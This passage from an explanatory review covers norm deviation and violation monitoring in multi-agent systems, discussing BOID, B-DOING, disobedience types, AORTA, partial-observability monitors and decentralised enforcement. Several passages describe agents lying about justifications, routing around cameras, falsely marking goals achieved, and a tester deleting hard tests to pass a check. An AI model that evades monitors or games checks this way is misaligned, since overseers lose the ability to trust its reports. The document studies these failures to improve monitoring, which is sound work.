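However, an objective may never be achieved if every agent that could achieve it declines, even though each refusal can be reasonable on its own. Suppose three medics could rescue a fan and each declines one rescue in five. All three decline in fewer than one case in a hundred if their reasons are unrelated (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), but in one case in five if they all decline for the same reason. Shared reasons are likely when the agents run the same program, because a fight that puts off one medic then puts off the others too. *Socially Conscious Decision-Making* (Glass and Grosz, 2003) gives a milder example, in which a team of system administrators all abandon their work to attend the same lecture by a Nobel Prize winner.

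This risk is a reason to limit deviation, though not necessarily to forbid it. Modgil and Luck, in *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals*, warn that a system may perform worse if the agent alone decides whether to comply, but also if enforcement is rigid. So the agent needs a way to decide which norms to break and when.

### Two ways for an agent to decide

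In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) build an agent from four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component contains rules of the form "if this holds, then that". The agent starts from its observations and applies belief rules until no more apply. It then applies one rule from the next component, returns to its belief rules to work out what follows, and continues until no rule applies. It skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts something it has already accepted, so earlier components can block later ones.

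An agent's type depends on the order in which it prioritises its beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Of the 24 possible orders, Broersen and colleagues consider the six that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires override its beliefs is engaged in wishful thinking. Obligations come before desires in a social agent and after them in a selfish one. But if intentions come before obligations, even a social agent will violate an obligation that conflicts with what it has already decided to do.

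*From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, by Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, proposes B-DOING, which replaces the fixed order with a comparison. According to Jensen and colleagues, it rates how desirable a state is and how bad it is to violate an obligation on the same scale, so a very desirable state can outweigh a violation.

The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose a medic has an obligation to stay beside the ambulance and a desire to help a fan who has collapsed across the street, but has not yet formed an intention to do either. Violating the obligation counts as a loss of 5. The gain is how much more the medic values the state in which it goes than the state in which it stays. The numbers are invented.

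| The fan's condition | Gain from going | Cost of violating | Social BOID agent | Selfish BOID agent | B-DOING agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sprained wrist | 3 | 5 | Stays | Goes | Stays |
| Not breathing | 9 | 5 | Stays | Goes | Goes |

Neither BOID agent responds to how much is at stake. The social one stays at its post while a fan suffocates, and the selfish one leaves over a sprained wrist. The B-DOING agent gets both cases right, but only if the value of helping and the cost of leaving are set correctly. If it valued helping with the wrist at 6, it would go, and in an open system only the agent's builder controls that value. If the organisation raised the cost to 10 to stop medics from leaving their posts, the medic would also stay when the fan was not breathing. BOID's fixed order is cruder but easier to predict, which matters to a designer who has to plan around the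 agent.

Broersen and colleagues did not intend a fixed order to settle every conflict. In one of their examples, Al must do one task for Bob and an incompatible one for Chris, and must tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's. Bob's task may be trivial while the damage from not telling him is large, so Al cannot choose well by comparing the two tasks alone. The full architecture therefore works out several complete sets of consequences, and a separate component selects one. An obligation to give notice, like Al's, is also useful to an organisation that permits deviation, because a medic that has to announce its refusal gives the others a chance to take over.

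### Agents with better offers

An agent that weighs what it would lose by deviating must first estimate that loss. In *The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation*, Grosz, Kraus and colleagues (2002) simulated agents that did this estimation repeatedly. They use "intention reconciliation" to mean deciding whether to keep a commitment when something incompatible with it comes up.

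In most of their experiments, 60 agents work as a team for 52 simulated weeks. Every week a scheduler hands out 2,000 tasks, about 33 per agent, each worth between 5 and 100. Randomly chosen agents also receive 600 outside offers, each of which clashes with a task and is worth at least as much as the best task. An agent that accepts an offer defaults on its task. If a colleague is free, that colleague does the task and earns its value; otherwise the task goes undone. The team loses value either way, but more when the task goes undone, and the members share the loss equally.

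In Glass and Grosz's model, an agent that defaults on a task to take another offer immediately earns the value of the offer minus its share of the team's loss, while an agent that stays earns the value of the task. If the offer is worth 150, the task is worth 50, and a team of 60 splits a loss of 120 equally, the agent earns 148 by defaulting instead of 50 by staying, and its 59 colleagues lose 118 between them.

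Grosz and colleagues tried two policies that make defaulting expensive later on. The first ranks agents by a score, which the system updates every week:

new score = 0.5 × old score − (defaults that a colleague covered) − 5 × (defaults that nobody covered)

When an agent with a clean record leaves one task undone, its score drops to −5, then recovers to −2.5 and −1.25 if it behaves. The agent with the best score receives the ten most valuable tasks it can do, the next agent the next ten, and so on until every agent has ten. The scheduler distributes the remaining tasks at random.

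Under the second policy, the scheduler assigns all tasks at random but cuts the pay for ten of each agent's tasks according to the agent's reputation score, where a higher score means a worse reputation. By Grosz and colleagues' formula, these tasks pay about half the normal rate at a score of 5 and less than 4 per cent at a score of 10, before a smaller cut for the whole team's reputation. An agent can predict its losses more easily than under the ranking policy, where they depend on what everyone else does.

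The agents could also have a kind of conscience, in the form of a private count of "brownie points" that rose when an agent turned down an offer and fell when it defaulted. The designer chose how much weight these points had in the agent's decisions.

In teams of identical agents, agents earned the most when they sometimes defaulted. Under the ranking policy, average income peaked when brownie points had a tenth of the weight in each decision and agents placed a moderate value on future income. More responsible agents turned down too many good offers, while less responsible ones imposed costs on the team that exceeded their extra earnings. Under the discount policy, agents did best when they gave brownie points no weight and valued future income more.

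The team's income, which counts only its tasks minus the costs of defaulting, tended to be higher under stricter treatment. Under discounts, agents defaulted less than under ranking, and the team tended to earn more while individuals earned somewhat less. The comparison of individual incomes is not quite fair, because the ranking policy had no equivalent of the cut for the team's reputation.

Much depended on whether another agent could step in. Under the ranking policy, replacements were always available as long as no more than two thirds of the agents had a task in any time slot. When every agent had a task, no replacement was ever available. More offers also used up the spare agents, so as the number of offers rose from 10 to 75 per cent of the number of tasks, the share of offers with no replacement available rose from 0.03 to 48 per cent. Individual income first rose with the number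 of offers, then fell because the costs of undone tasks outgrew what the agents earned elsewhere. Under the discount policy, agents defaulted less and the share without a replacement reached only 5.6 per cent.

Grosz and colleagues also mixed more and less responsible agents. The less responsible ones earned slightly more than their colleagues by free riding: they kept all of each offer while the team shared the cost. But a team of only such agents earned less per head than a fully responsible team. Grosz and colleagues expect that charging the defaulter the full cost would practically stop defaults, raising the team's income but significantly lowering individual incomes. They did not test this. They also report, from work by Teague and Sonenberg, that penalties may lead agents that expect a better offer later to avoid committing to joint tasks in the first place.

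These results support permitted deviation only from the agents' point of view, because every offer benefits the agent that accepts it but does not advance the team's objectives. Grosz and colleagues mention a default that would help the team, in which an agent drops a routine backup to help recover a crashed system, but the experiments include no such case. In the experiments, every agent can also do every task. In the football scenario, a medic cannot stand in for a police officer, so replacements would run out sooner.

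### Directives that come with expectations

*Organizationally Adept Agents*, by Corkill, Durfee and colleagues, addresses the case those experiments leave out, where a directive no longer suits the circumstances. The designer gives each agent guidelines and the expectations they are based on. The agent follows the guidelines while those expectations hold and may adjust its behaviour when they don't.

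Their example comes from RoboCup Rescue, a simulated disaster in a city. The designer divides the city into four regions and puts a centre in charge of the fire brigades in each. One centre has three brigades. According to its guidelines, it should typically face at most three small fires, one small and one medium fire, or one large fire at a time. Each of these combinations needs exactly three brigades. If more fires break out, the centre can tell that the designer did not plan for these conditions.

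The centre still has to judge what kind of failure this is. The designer may have expected a brief burst of fires, so the centre can wait or borrow a brigade from a neighbour. If the overload keeps recurring, the two centres can make a lasting agreement to transfer a brigade, move the boundary, let their regions overlap, share a brigade, or have one centre coordinate both. They then report their changes so that the designer can revise the organisation if necessary. This partly addresses the worry that everyone will decline, because a centre that cannot handle a fire looks for another that can.

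Corkill and colleagues give the agent a formula for choosing among goals. A goal's value is its importance multiplied by a weighted sum of three preferences, those of the agent, the organisation and the other agents. Suppose a centre can fight only one of two equally distant fires, one inside its region and one outside. The three weights are equal, and the centre's own preference for each fire is 0.5. The organisation's preference is 1 for the fire inside and 0 for the fire outside. Nobody has asked for help, so the other agents' preferences are 0. The fire inside scores its importance times (0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.5, and the fire outside scores its importance times 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. The centre therefore leaves its region only if the building outside is more than three times as important as the one inside. A request from the neighbouring centre raises the score of the fire outside. If the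 buildings are equally important, the choice then depends on whether the centre gives more weight to requests or to its guidelines.

The guidelines influence the centre without binding it, which offers an alternative to both BOID's fixed order and B-DOING's cost of violation. The evidence for this approach is thin. Corkill and colleagues had only begun to build such agents, and they demonstrated the formula in a few scenarios with fixed weights, without counting how many buildings it saved. They did find that the wrong weights cause trouble, since two centres that both put their own interests first may both request brigades for the same fire and send too many. They also concede that the approach is less useful to agents that cannot measure their own performance or do not know what their neighbours expect.

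In a regulated design, written expectations also give a monitor something to check. For example, a centre can easily justify leaving its region during five fires, but not during a single small one.

### Four kinds of disobedience

Most organisations don't write down such expectations, so a monitor that finds a violation has to work out what kind it is. Slavkovik and colleagues call an intentional violation of a norm "disobedience". They distinguish four kinds and assign a different response to each.

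| Kind | Example | What the agent wants | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct violation | The taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | To stay unnoticed, or to gain more than the fine costs | Sanction the agent and check whether monitoring needs to improve |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | To have the fine waived; it does not mind who sees | Record the violation and waive or reduce the sanction |
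| Civil disobedience | Activists post nudity that a platform bans, so that it will allow images about breastfeeding and breast cancer | To be seen and to change the rule, at the price of a ban | Sanction the agent and pass the protest to whoever reviews the norms |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines do not matter to the rich | To be seen and sanctioned | Sanction the agent, keep it out of the process for reforming norms, and review the sanctions |

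An agent that reasons about these responses has to choose how to disobey as well as whether to. Slavkovik and colleagues work through the activists' choice by weighing the reasons for protesting separately from the reasons against obeying. In their invented figures, the reasons for open protest weigh 8 and the reasons against it weigh 3, so protest is acceptable. The reasons against obeying weigh 5 and the reasons for it weigh 4, so protest is also required. If the fear of a ban added one point in favour of obeying, the reasons for and against obeying would be equal, and the activists could acceptably either protest or obey.

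The institution cannot see these weights. It first establishes that somebody has violated a norm and then looks for the agent's reasons. The violation counts as an exception if the agent offers a justification that passes checking and the policy allows a waiver. Civil disobedience requires a public declaration, an acceptable explanation, a declared protest and a willingness to accept the sanction. Trolling requires a public declaration without any reason, a sign such as boasting, and evidence that the agent wants the sanction. A violation is unintentional if the agent has a valid excuse, such as not having known about the norm. Any other violation counts as direct.

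A monitor that sees only behaviour cannot tell the four kinds apart. Suppose it records only speeds, and measures them perfectly. The taxi in a hurry, the taxi with the sick passenger, the show-off's car and a car whose map gives the wrong limit all produce the same record, that of a car doing more than 50 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The institution has no reason on file for any of them, so it treats all four as direct violations and fines them.

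A longer record of an agent's behaviour helps a little to show why it deviates. A car that speeds only on the way to hospitals probably carries patients, and one that slows down near every camera is probably hiding something. But a car that always speeds may belong to a show-off or to somebody who is impatient. Protest is easier to recognise when the behaviour is itself a message, as it is on the platform, because the activists can state their reasons in the post.

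The institution can ask agents for their reasons, but some of them will lie. The taxi in a hurry has an incentive to invent a sick passenger, since a justified exception is the only disobedience that can escape the sanction. Slavkovik and colleagues require at least that a justification be relevant, fit the agent's account of events and not contradict reliable evidence. An invented passenger passes this test unless the institution has evidence about who was in the car. A troll has less to gain from lying because it is sanctioned either way, but by declaring a protest it can bring its complaint to the people who review the norms.

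Slavkovik and colleagues offer this as a conceptual scheme and have not tested it on a running system. They assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and they leave for later work how an agent could contest its classification. A taxi that had a sick passenger but no evidence of one would have to pay the fine.

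## How can a deviation be detected?

A monitor can detect the violation of a prohibition as soon as the forbidden state occurs. For example, if a medic must not leave the ambulance unattended, the monitor only needs to see the ambulance standing empty. Obligations are harder to monitor, because an agent that has not yet done what it must do may still do it.

In their 2017 paper on AORTA, Jensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of borrowing a book from a friend, which creates an obligation to return it. If the obligation counted as violated until the book was back, every borrower would be in violation from the first day. If it counted as violated only once returning the book had become impossible, a borrower who burned the book would violate it, but one who kept it on a shelf for thirty years would not.

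### The life cycle of an obligation

Jensen and colleagues solve this by giving each obligation a condition and a deadline, written O(p < δ | c). Once the condition c holds, somebody must achieve the state p before the deadline δ. For example, once a medic has located an injured fan (c), the medic must get the fan into the ambulance (p) before twenty minutes have passed (δ). Such an obligation can be in four states.

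| State | How the obligation gets there | What can happen next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specified | The designer attaches it to a role | It becomes activated |
| Activated | c holds and an agent has the role | It becomes fulfilled or violated |
| Fulfilled | p holds before δ does | Nothing; the agent can no longer violate it |
| Violated | δ holds and nobody has achieved p | Nothing; the violation is permanent |

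The specified obligation is a template for particular obligations. When Bob borrows *1984* from a library, the general obligation on readers to return books produces a particular obligation on Bob to return *1984*. Jensen and colleagues assume for simplicity that each particular obligation activates only once, so if Bob borrowed *1984* again next year, he would not be obliged to return it. A violation can also be the condition for a new obligation, such as one to pay a fine.

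An obligation is fulfilled once its result is achieved, no matter who achieves it. If a colleague carries the fan to the ambulance, the medic has fulfilled its obligation without doing anything. Jensen and colleagues defend this by pointing out that it would be odd to punish somebody for not returning a book that someone else had returned. But this also means that a monitor will find no violation when a medic ignores its role, as long as others do its work.

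The deadline can be an event instead of a time. Jensen and colleagues use such deadlines to translate landmarks, the partially ordered states of the football organisation, into obligations. Suppose medics must locate a fan, then get the fan into the ambulance, and only then let the ambulance depart. Getting the fan into the ambulance becomes an obligation that activates when they locate the fan and expires when the ambulance departs. But if the ambulance never departs, the deadline never arrives, and the medics could leave the fan on the ground indefinitely without violating the obligation.

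### A monitor inside every agent

AORTA puts the monitoring inside the agents. Each agent has its own copy of the AORTA component, which alternates with the agent's ordinary reasoning and goes through three phases.

- In the obligation check, it compares every obligation it has on record with what the agent believes, and updates which obligations are active, fulfilled or violated. It does this for the obligations of other agents as well as its own.
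- In option generation, it lists what the agent could do about the organisation, such as taking up or leaving a role, pursuing an objective, delegating it, or telling another agent something that agent depends on.
- In action execution, it selects at most one of these options, using rules that the programmer has written for the agent.

There is no official record of who has violated what. Each agent has only its own beliefs about the organisation, which can be wrong or differ from those of other agents. Jensen and colleagues do not consider this much of a problem, since people in real organisations also disagree about the facts.

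One example of AORTA in use is a call for bids to build a bridge. Dave is the contractor, Eve evaluates the bids, and Alice, Bob and Charlie are the bidders. At the start, every agent records that each bidder is obliged to submit a bid by time 5. By time 4, Bob has bid 10 and Charlie 12, and both have told Dave. Alice has still not bid at time 5, so every agent records a violation by her. When she later bids 6, her obligation is removed from the list of active ones, but the violation remains because AORTA has no rule for deleting violations.

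Under her rules, Eve checks whether a bid complies with the terms only if the bidder has no violation on record, and she evaluates only bids that pass. She therefore skips Alice's bid, and Bob wins. The paper does not say what the numbers measure, but if they are prices, Alice made the lowest bid, and Dave pays 10 instead of 6. Eve could still evaluate Alice's bid if this served her own interests, since AORTA does not control her other plans. But Dave has his own record of Alice's violation and could ignore her bid.

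In AORTA, an agent records a violation when it believes that the deadline has arrived and has no belief that the objective has been achieved. In the example, Bob and Charlie send their bids to Dave, and Eve receives them from him only after time 5. At the deadline, she has no more evidence of a bid from Bob or Charlie than of one from Alice. Applied literally, the rule should make her record violations by all three bidders, leaving her no bids to evaluate.

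The opposite mistake, missing a real violation, is also possible. If an agent learns in the same check that the deadline has passed and that a bid has arrived, it believes there is a bid and treats the obligation as fulfilled, even if the bid was late. A designer could avoid both mistakes by timestamping every bid and making sure that reports reach the evaluator before she judges anyone.

AORTA's developers chose the tender example to demonstrate how the rules are meant to work. They write that they are not aiming at a full evaluation and had so far programmed only an earlier version of AORTA. They did not compare AORTA with any other way of monitoring or count how often its agents made mistakes.

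### Missed violations and false accusations

A monitor can fail to record a norm violation, or it can make a false accusation by recording a violation when the agent complied. Measures that reduce one kind of error often increase the other.

Suppose 100 agents have to submit bids by a deadline, and 90 do so. Because of network delays, 5 of these 90 bids reach the monitor after the deadline. Of the other 10 agents, 6 submit a bid late and 4 never submit one. Every bid includes the time the agent sent it.

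| When the monitor records a violation | Violations caught | Violations missed | False accusations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whenever no bid has arrived by the deadline | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Only when it has a bid sent after the deadline | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Under AORTA's rule, the monitor accuses every agent whose bid has not arrived by the deadline. This catches every agent that misses the deadline, but a third of the accusations are false. That share would grow if fewer agents were late. If only 1 agent in 100 missed the deadline and the network delayed the same proportion of punctual bids as before, more than four in five accusations would be false. A monitor that accuses only when it has proof makes no false accusations, but an agent can escape it by never submitting a bid.

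Which error is worse depends largely on what happens to the accused. A false accusation does little harm if it only prompts a closer look, but a great deal if it leads to expulsion. Both errors can also make a sanction less of a deterrent, because an agent gains less by complying if it might escape the sanction when it violates the norm, or receive it when it complies.

### Inferring what the monitor did not see

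Monitors usually miss violations because they cannot see everything. For example, speed cameras are expensive, so traffic authorities install them only in a few places. Most work on norm monitoring before *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) assumed that monitors observe every action. Criado and Such dropped this assumption and looked for a way to catch more violations without making false accusations.

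Their monitor reports only what it can prove. If it has not observed every agent's actions, it can still establish that an agent violated a prohibition or fulfilled an obligation, because a single action can prove either. It cannot establish that an agent violated an obligation, because the required action may be among those it did not observe, so it returns "unknown". A deadline determines when an unfulfilled obligation becomes a violation, but the monitor still needs complete observations to establish that nobody fulfilled it in time.

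The monitor can fill some of the gaps in its observations by working out what agents must have done from where they were before and afterwards. Criado and Such give the example of three robots in a building with six offices, A to F. A robot must not move into an office that is occupied when the robot sets off. Cameras cover only the corridors between A and B, B and C, and B and F.

Robot 1 starts in A, robot 2 in D and robot 3 in E. Robot 1 moves to B on camera, while robots 2 and 3 move into A through corridors without cameras. These two violate the norm because robot 1 was still in A when they set off. The cameras record only robot 1's move, which was allowed.

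A camera then records robot 3 leaving A for B. Robot 3 must have been in A, and since it was in E one step earlier, it must have moved from E to A. The monitor can now identify this violation even though no camera recorded it. Robot 2 is never on camera, but the corridors from D lead only to A and E, and both were occupied, so it violated the norm whichever way it went.

Robot 2 also could not comply, since robots in this example have to move at every step. Criado and Such say that their monitor identifies violations but does not determine who is responsible for them. They suggest that cases like robot 2's can reveal a badly designed norm, though an agent may also have put itself in a position where every option is forbidden.

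Criado and Such offer two methods for this kind of inference. The exhaustive method lists every combination of actions by unseen agents that fits what the monitor knows, and accepts only the actions that occur in all of them. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unseen agents, so ten robots with four possible moves each give 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. The approximate method considers each agent separately, so it checks only 40 moves for the same ten robots. Settling one robot's move may narrow down another's, so the method repeats the check, but even ten rounds require only 400 checks. It also includes the shortcut used to detect robot 2's violation, which is that an agent must have violated a norm if all its possible actions were forbidden.

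In simulations of buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, the exhaustive method was too slow to use, but the approximate method caught many violations that the cameras had missed.

| Corridors with cameras | Violations caught by cameras alone | Violations caught with approximate inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

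In small buildings, where Criado and Such could run both methods, the approximate method did slightly better because of its shortcut. With cameras in 40 per cent of the corridors, it detected 72 per cent of violations and the exhaustive method 68 per cent. The exhaustive method did better in randomly generated environments with several norms, where some actions were possible only in combination with others. With up to five agents and a 40 per cent chance of observing each action, it detected 56 per cent of violations, compared with 45 per cent for the approximate method and 32 per cent for direct observation.

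These figures probably overstate how well the methods would work against agents that try to avoid detection. The simulated robots chose their moves at random, but an agent that knew where the cameras were could plan its route around them. The monitor would then have fewer sightings to draw inferences from.

Protection against false accusations also depends on Criado and Such's assumption that only agents' actions change the world. If a technician picked up robot 3 in E and put it down in A, the monitor would accuse the robot of a move it did not make.

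### Changing the norm to suit the monitor

A designer who cannot improve the monitor or fill the gaps in what it observes may be able to change the norm instead. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) shows how to replace a norm with a weaker one that the available monitor can check perfectly.

In their example, a road has a speed limit of 60 mph, and cars drive at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can detect only whether a car is doing more than 70, so it can't distinguish a car at 60, which complies, from one at 70, which doesn't. The solution is to enforce a prohibition on driving faster than 70 instead. Every car that violates this norm also violates the original one, so there are no false accusations, but all the cars at 70 go undetected. If 600 cars drive at 60, 300 at 70 and 100 at 80, the camera catches 100 of the 400 violations.

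Alechina and colleagues give a general method for deriving a new norm from one with a condition and a deadline. If the monitor cannot tell whether an agent has violated the original norm, the agent does not count as violating the new one.

- An obligation activates only when its condition certainly holds. Any state that might count as fulfilling it does so, and the deadline passes only when it has certainly passed.
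- A prohibition also activates only when its condition certainly holds. It covers only states that are certainly forbidden, and it ends as soon as it might have ended.

Alechina and colleagues prove that the resulting norm is optimal, in that any other norm the monitor could check without making false accusations would miss at least as many violations. But the method can be slow, because it has to consider every combination of answers to the yes-or-no questions the monitor can ask about a situation. Ten questions have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million. They also show that the problem itself is hard, so a much faster method that always finds the best norm is unlikely to exist.

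The designer can also choose which part of the norm to give up. With a few accurate cameras, the designer could enforce the exact limit, but only near the cameras. Many cheap ones would cover more of the road, but the designer would have to tolerate higher speeds to allow for their errors. Similarly, in the tender, a designer worried about delayed reports could keep the deadline at time 5 but record violations only at time 6.

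Alechina and colleagues note that agents need to know which norms are in force to decide rationally whether to comply. This makes the weaker norm less attractive than it appears from the figures above. Once drivers learn what the camera can detect, those who now drive at 60 have no reason to fear a fine for driving at 70, and the number of missed violations may grow.

The risk is greater when the new norm replaces a goal with a sign that the goal has been met. Alechina and colleagues mention a university rule requiring lecturers to return feedback to students by a deadline. Software cannot easily judge the quality of feedback, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. A lecturer who wants to help students will usually pass this check, but so will one who pastes the same paragraph into every message.

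### What no finite record can settle

Some requirements cannot be monitored even with perfect observation, because a monitor that works while the system is running has only a record of what has happened so far, and the system may run indefinitely. *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement* (Testerink, 2017) therefore allows a monitor three verdicts on a requirement: "true" if the requirement will hold whatever happens later, "false" if it will fail whatever happens later, and "unknown" if the answer still depends on the future.

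The form of a requirement determines which verdicts are possible. The following examples assume that the medic's work has no planned end.

| What the medic must do | Can a finite record show that it complied? | Can a finite record show that it did not? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never leave the ambulance unattended | No | Yes |
| Rescue the fan at some point | Yes | No |
| Rescue the fan before midnight | Yes | Yes |
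| Always come back to the ambulance again at some later time | No | No |

A monitor can never tell whether a medic meets the last requirement, because the medic may stop returning after a thousand returns or come back after a year away.

Testerink calls a requirement monitorable, given what has happened so far, if at least one possible continuation would lead to a verdict of true or false. It is strictly monitorable if every possible continuation would eventually do so. The obligation to rescue the fan at some point is monitorable but not strictly so, because the monitor will reach a verdict if the rescue happens but may otherwise wait forever. Adding a deadline that is certain to arrive makes the obligation strictly monitorable.

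Once a requirement stops being monitorable, it can never become monitorable again, so the designer can switch off the monitor and save computing power. It is better to notice the problem earlier and rewrite the norm, for example as "Come back to the ambulance at least once an hour". This is close to what the designer probably meant, and a monitor can detect a violation after the first hour without a visit.

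### From records to facts

All these methods start from facts such as "Bob has submitted a bid" or "the car is doing more than 70", which a person or system must first extract from raw data. *Monitoring norms*, a survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, describes surveillance systems that recognise brief activities in single video frames, such as walking or moving abruptly, and then combine them to infer that two people are fighting. Sources can also conflict, as when buses and road sensors give different information about congestion. The guarantees against false accusations in the methods of Criado and Such and of Alechina and colleagues depend on the extracted facts being correct.

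A norm that refers only to observable facts may still be impractical to check because the computation takes too long. Dastani and colleagues count such norms as non-verifiable, along with norms that refer to things nobody can observe.

Their survey also describes two approaches from computer security that could help detect deviations more generally. Misuse detection looks for signs of known attacks, while anomaly detection builds a model of normal behaviour and looks for departures from it. Checking agents against a list of norms resembles misuse detection, and it will overlook a medic that neglects its role in a way the designer forgot to prohibit. Anomaly detection might flag this medic because it behaves unlike the others, but it might also flag a medic that has found a better route to the ambulance, so a person or another program would have to check each case.

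Agents built on language models leave long records in ordinary language, which makes extracting facts a particular problem. The investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had less trouble with missing observations than with working out what the transcripts meant.

A designer can reduce the need for interpretation by writing norms about events that the system records in a fixed format. Suppose one agent writes a program and another has to test it. The tester's thoroughness is a matter of judgement, but an obligation to run the test suite after receiving the code and before anyone releases it has a clear condition, objective and deadline. A monitor can check compliance from the command log without reading the agents' messages, although a tester that had deleted all the difficult tests would also comply.

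## Who should monitor, a central body or the agents?

Criado and Such divide monitoring systems by who does the monitoring. The infrastructure can monitor the agents, through either a single institution or several monitors that share the work. Alternatively, the agents can monitor each other, either as participants in an interaction or only as observers. For example, when a medic asks a police officer to remove a fan, the medic will notice if the officer doesn't come, and so might a second medic standing nearby.

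| Who monitors | What they can observe | Whom the others must trust | What happens if they fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One institutional monitor | Whatever its sensors and incoming reports cover, anywhere in the system | That monitor | All monitoring stops |
| Several infrastructure monitors | Their own areas, and more if they exchange information | Every monitor that contributed to a verdict | Violations that depend on the missing information go undetected, but other monitoring continues |
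| Agents that take part in the interaction | What their partners did or failed to do | An agent that may gain from its own complaint | The violation may remain unknown to everyone else |
| Agents that only observe | Whatever happens near them | An agent that may not have looked carefully | Another observer may step in, if there is one |

A single monitor can compare all the reports it receives and reach one verdict per case, so its verdicts can't contradict each other as the separate records of AORTA's agents can. But it may miss violations because it doesn't observe every action. In Criado and Such's larger randomly generated environments, a monitor with an 80 per cent chance of observing each action detected only 65 per cent of violations when it made no inferences about the actions it hadn't observed.

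Testerink gives other reasons to avoid a single monitor. It is a single point of failure, it has to handle every new agent, and nobody can take it down for maintenance while the system runs. The law may also forbid collecting all the data in one place, since government departments, for example, face strict rules about who may obtain which data. With several monitors, the designer can add more as the system grows, update them one at a time, and assign every norm to at least two of them so that the failure of one doesn't leave a norm unmonitored.

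Agents in an interaction often know things nobody else does, but they also have a stake in it. A medic that failed to rescue a fan can blame the police officer, and two agents that both gain from a violation have no reason to report it. An agent that only observes has less reason to lie, but also less reason to pay attention. According to Criado and Such, the main drawback of relying on agents is that their programmers have to implement the monitoring. The designer of an open system can't make the programmers do this.

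Some designs mix the arrangements. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes one in which trusted observers report what they see to separate monitors, which decide whether it violates a norm.

### Artefacts that detect and agents that judge

Kitio, Boissier, Hübner and Ricci also separate detection from decision, in a paper on open organisations in the *Preliminary Proceedings of COIN 2007 @ DURHAM*, edited by Noriega and Padget (2007). They object that middleware has "too much power" because it both detects and blocks an agent's attempt to do something its organisation does not allow, and the agents take no part in the decision.

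Their alternative is ORA4MAS, an infrastructure made of organisational artefacts and organisational agents. An artefact is a shared object that agents can use and inspect but has no goals of its own. Kitio and colleagues compare it to a coffee machine, with buttons to press and a display to read. *A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations* (Boissier and Hübner, 2009) describes five kinds of artefact, which could serve the football organisation as follows.

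- The OrgBoard holds the specification of the organisation and a list of the other boards.
- Each group has a GroupBoard, which records who holds which role. An agent has to use this board to become a medic, and the board rejects the request if the group is full or the agent already holds an incompatible role.
- Each joint task has a SchemeBoard, which records who has committed to which part of the task and which goals they have achieved. Once the medics have located the fan, it marks the goal of getting the fan into the ambulance as possible.
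- A NormativeBoard tracks whether each norm is inactive, active, fulfilled or unfulfilled.
- A ReputationBoard calculates scores from the information on the other boards.

Suppose a medic has committed to rescuing a fan, and the deadline passes with the fan still on the ground. The NormativeBoard shows the obligation as unfulfilled, but the agents decide whether this counts as a violation and whether it deserves a sanction. An organisational agent might excuse the medic after finding that no police officer had cleared the way.

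The ReputationBoard is meant to support indirect sanctions. It scores each agent on obedience (the share of its obligatory goals that it achieved), pro-activeness (how much it achieved without being obliged to) and results (the share of its joint tasks that succeeded). It then takes a weighted average. If obedience counts double, a medic that scores 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 gets (2 × 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.55. The results score depends partly on the medic's colleagues, so the medic has a reason to choose good partners. Other agents decide what to make of the average, so Boissier and Hübner do not treat it as the agent's reputation. They remark that an agent that often breaks norms might be well regarded in an organisation where every agent does so.

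The boards are only as reliable as the information they receive. In Boissier and Hübner's design, the agents mark goals as achieved. A medic could therefore mark the rescue as complete while the fan is still on the ground, and the NormativeBoard would show the medic's obligation as fulfilled. Unless somebody checks these entries, the organisation relies on agents to report on themselves, even though the infrastructure appears to do the monitoring.

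The subtitle of Kitio and colleagues' paper, "giving the power back to the agents", is partly justified. An agent can consider the circumstances when it judges a violation, and the agents can read the rules and records that middleware would have hidden from them. They can also create and replace artefacts while the system runs.

However, the artefacts block some actions. A medic cannot join a full group, and it cannot commit to part of a joint task that already has its maximum number of agents. In principle, agents are free not to use an artefact, but an agent that avoids the GroupBoard cannot adopt a role.

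ORA4MAS lets the designer give control to the agents, but it also matters which agents get it. The system assigns the status of organisational agent at deployment. Agents that do ordinary work can hold this status too, but if the designer reserves it for a few managers, the medics are controlled by those managers instead of by middleware and still have no say over their sanctions. Boissier and Hübner also had no general architecture for organisational agents yet, so they left open how these agents would reach a fair judgement.

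### How several monitors can detect what none can see alone

A norm can depend on facts that no single monitor can observe. Testerink gives the example of a motorway with a priority lane that only cars with a permit may use when traffic is dense. One institution maintains the permit database, another maintains the register of fines, and two others each monitor a stretch of motorway.

| Question | Who can answer it |
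| --- | --- |
| Is the car in the priority lane? | The institution that monitors that stretch |
| Is traffic dense on both stretches? | The two motorway institutions together |
| Does the car have a permit? | The permit institution |

Testerink calls enforcement decoupled when one institution detects a violation and another imposes the sanction. For example, a motorway institution can detect a car in the priority lane, but to determine whether the car is allowed there, it has to check with the permit institution and find out how dense traffic is on the other stretch. If the car is in violation, the motorway institution notifies the institution that issues fines.

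The group can detect a violation only if each relevant fact is visible to at least one monitor and the monitors can combine what they know. An institution may be allowed to share data with some institutions but not others, so a fact that one institution has observed may still be unavailable where it is needed. The monitors don't have to share everything, though. The permit institution only has to answer yes or no about one car, without sharing the rest of its database.

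Testerink compares two ways for monitors to share information over time. Suppose that a car passing point 1 during a traffic jam at point 2 must go through point 3 before it leaves at point 5. Each point has its own monitor.

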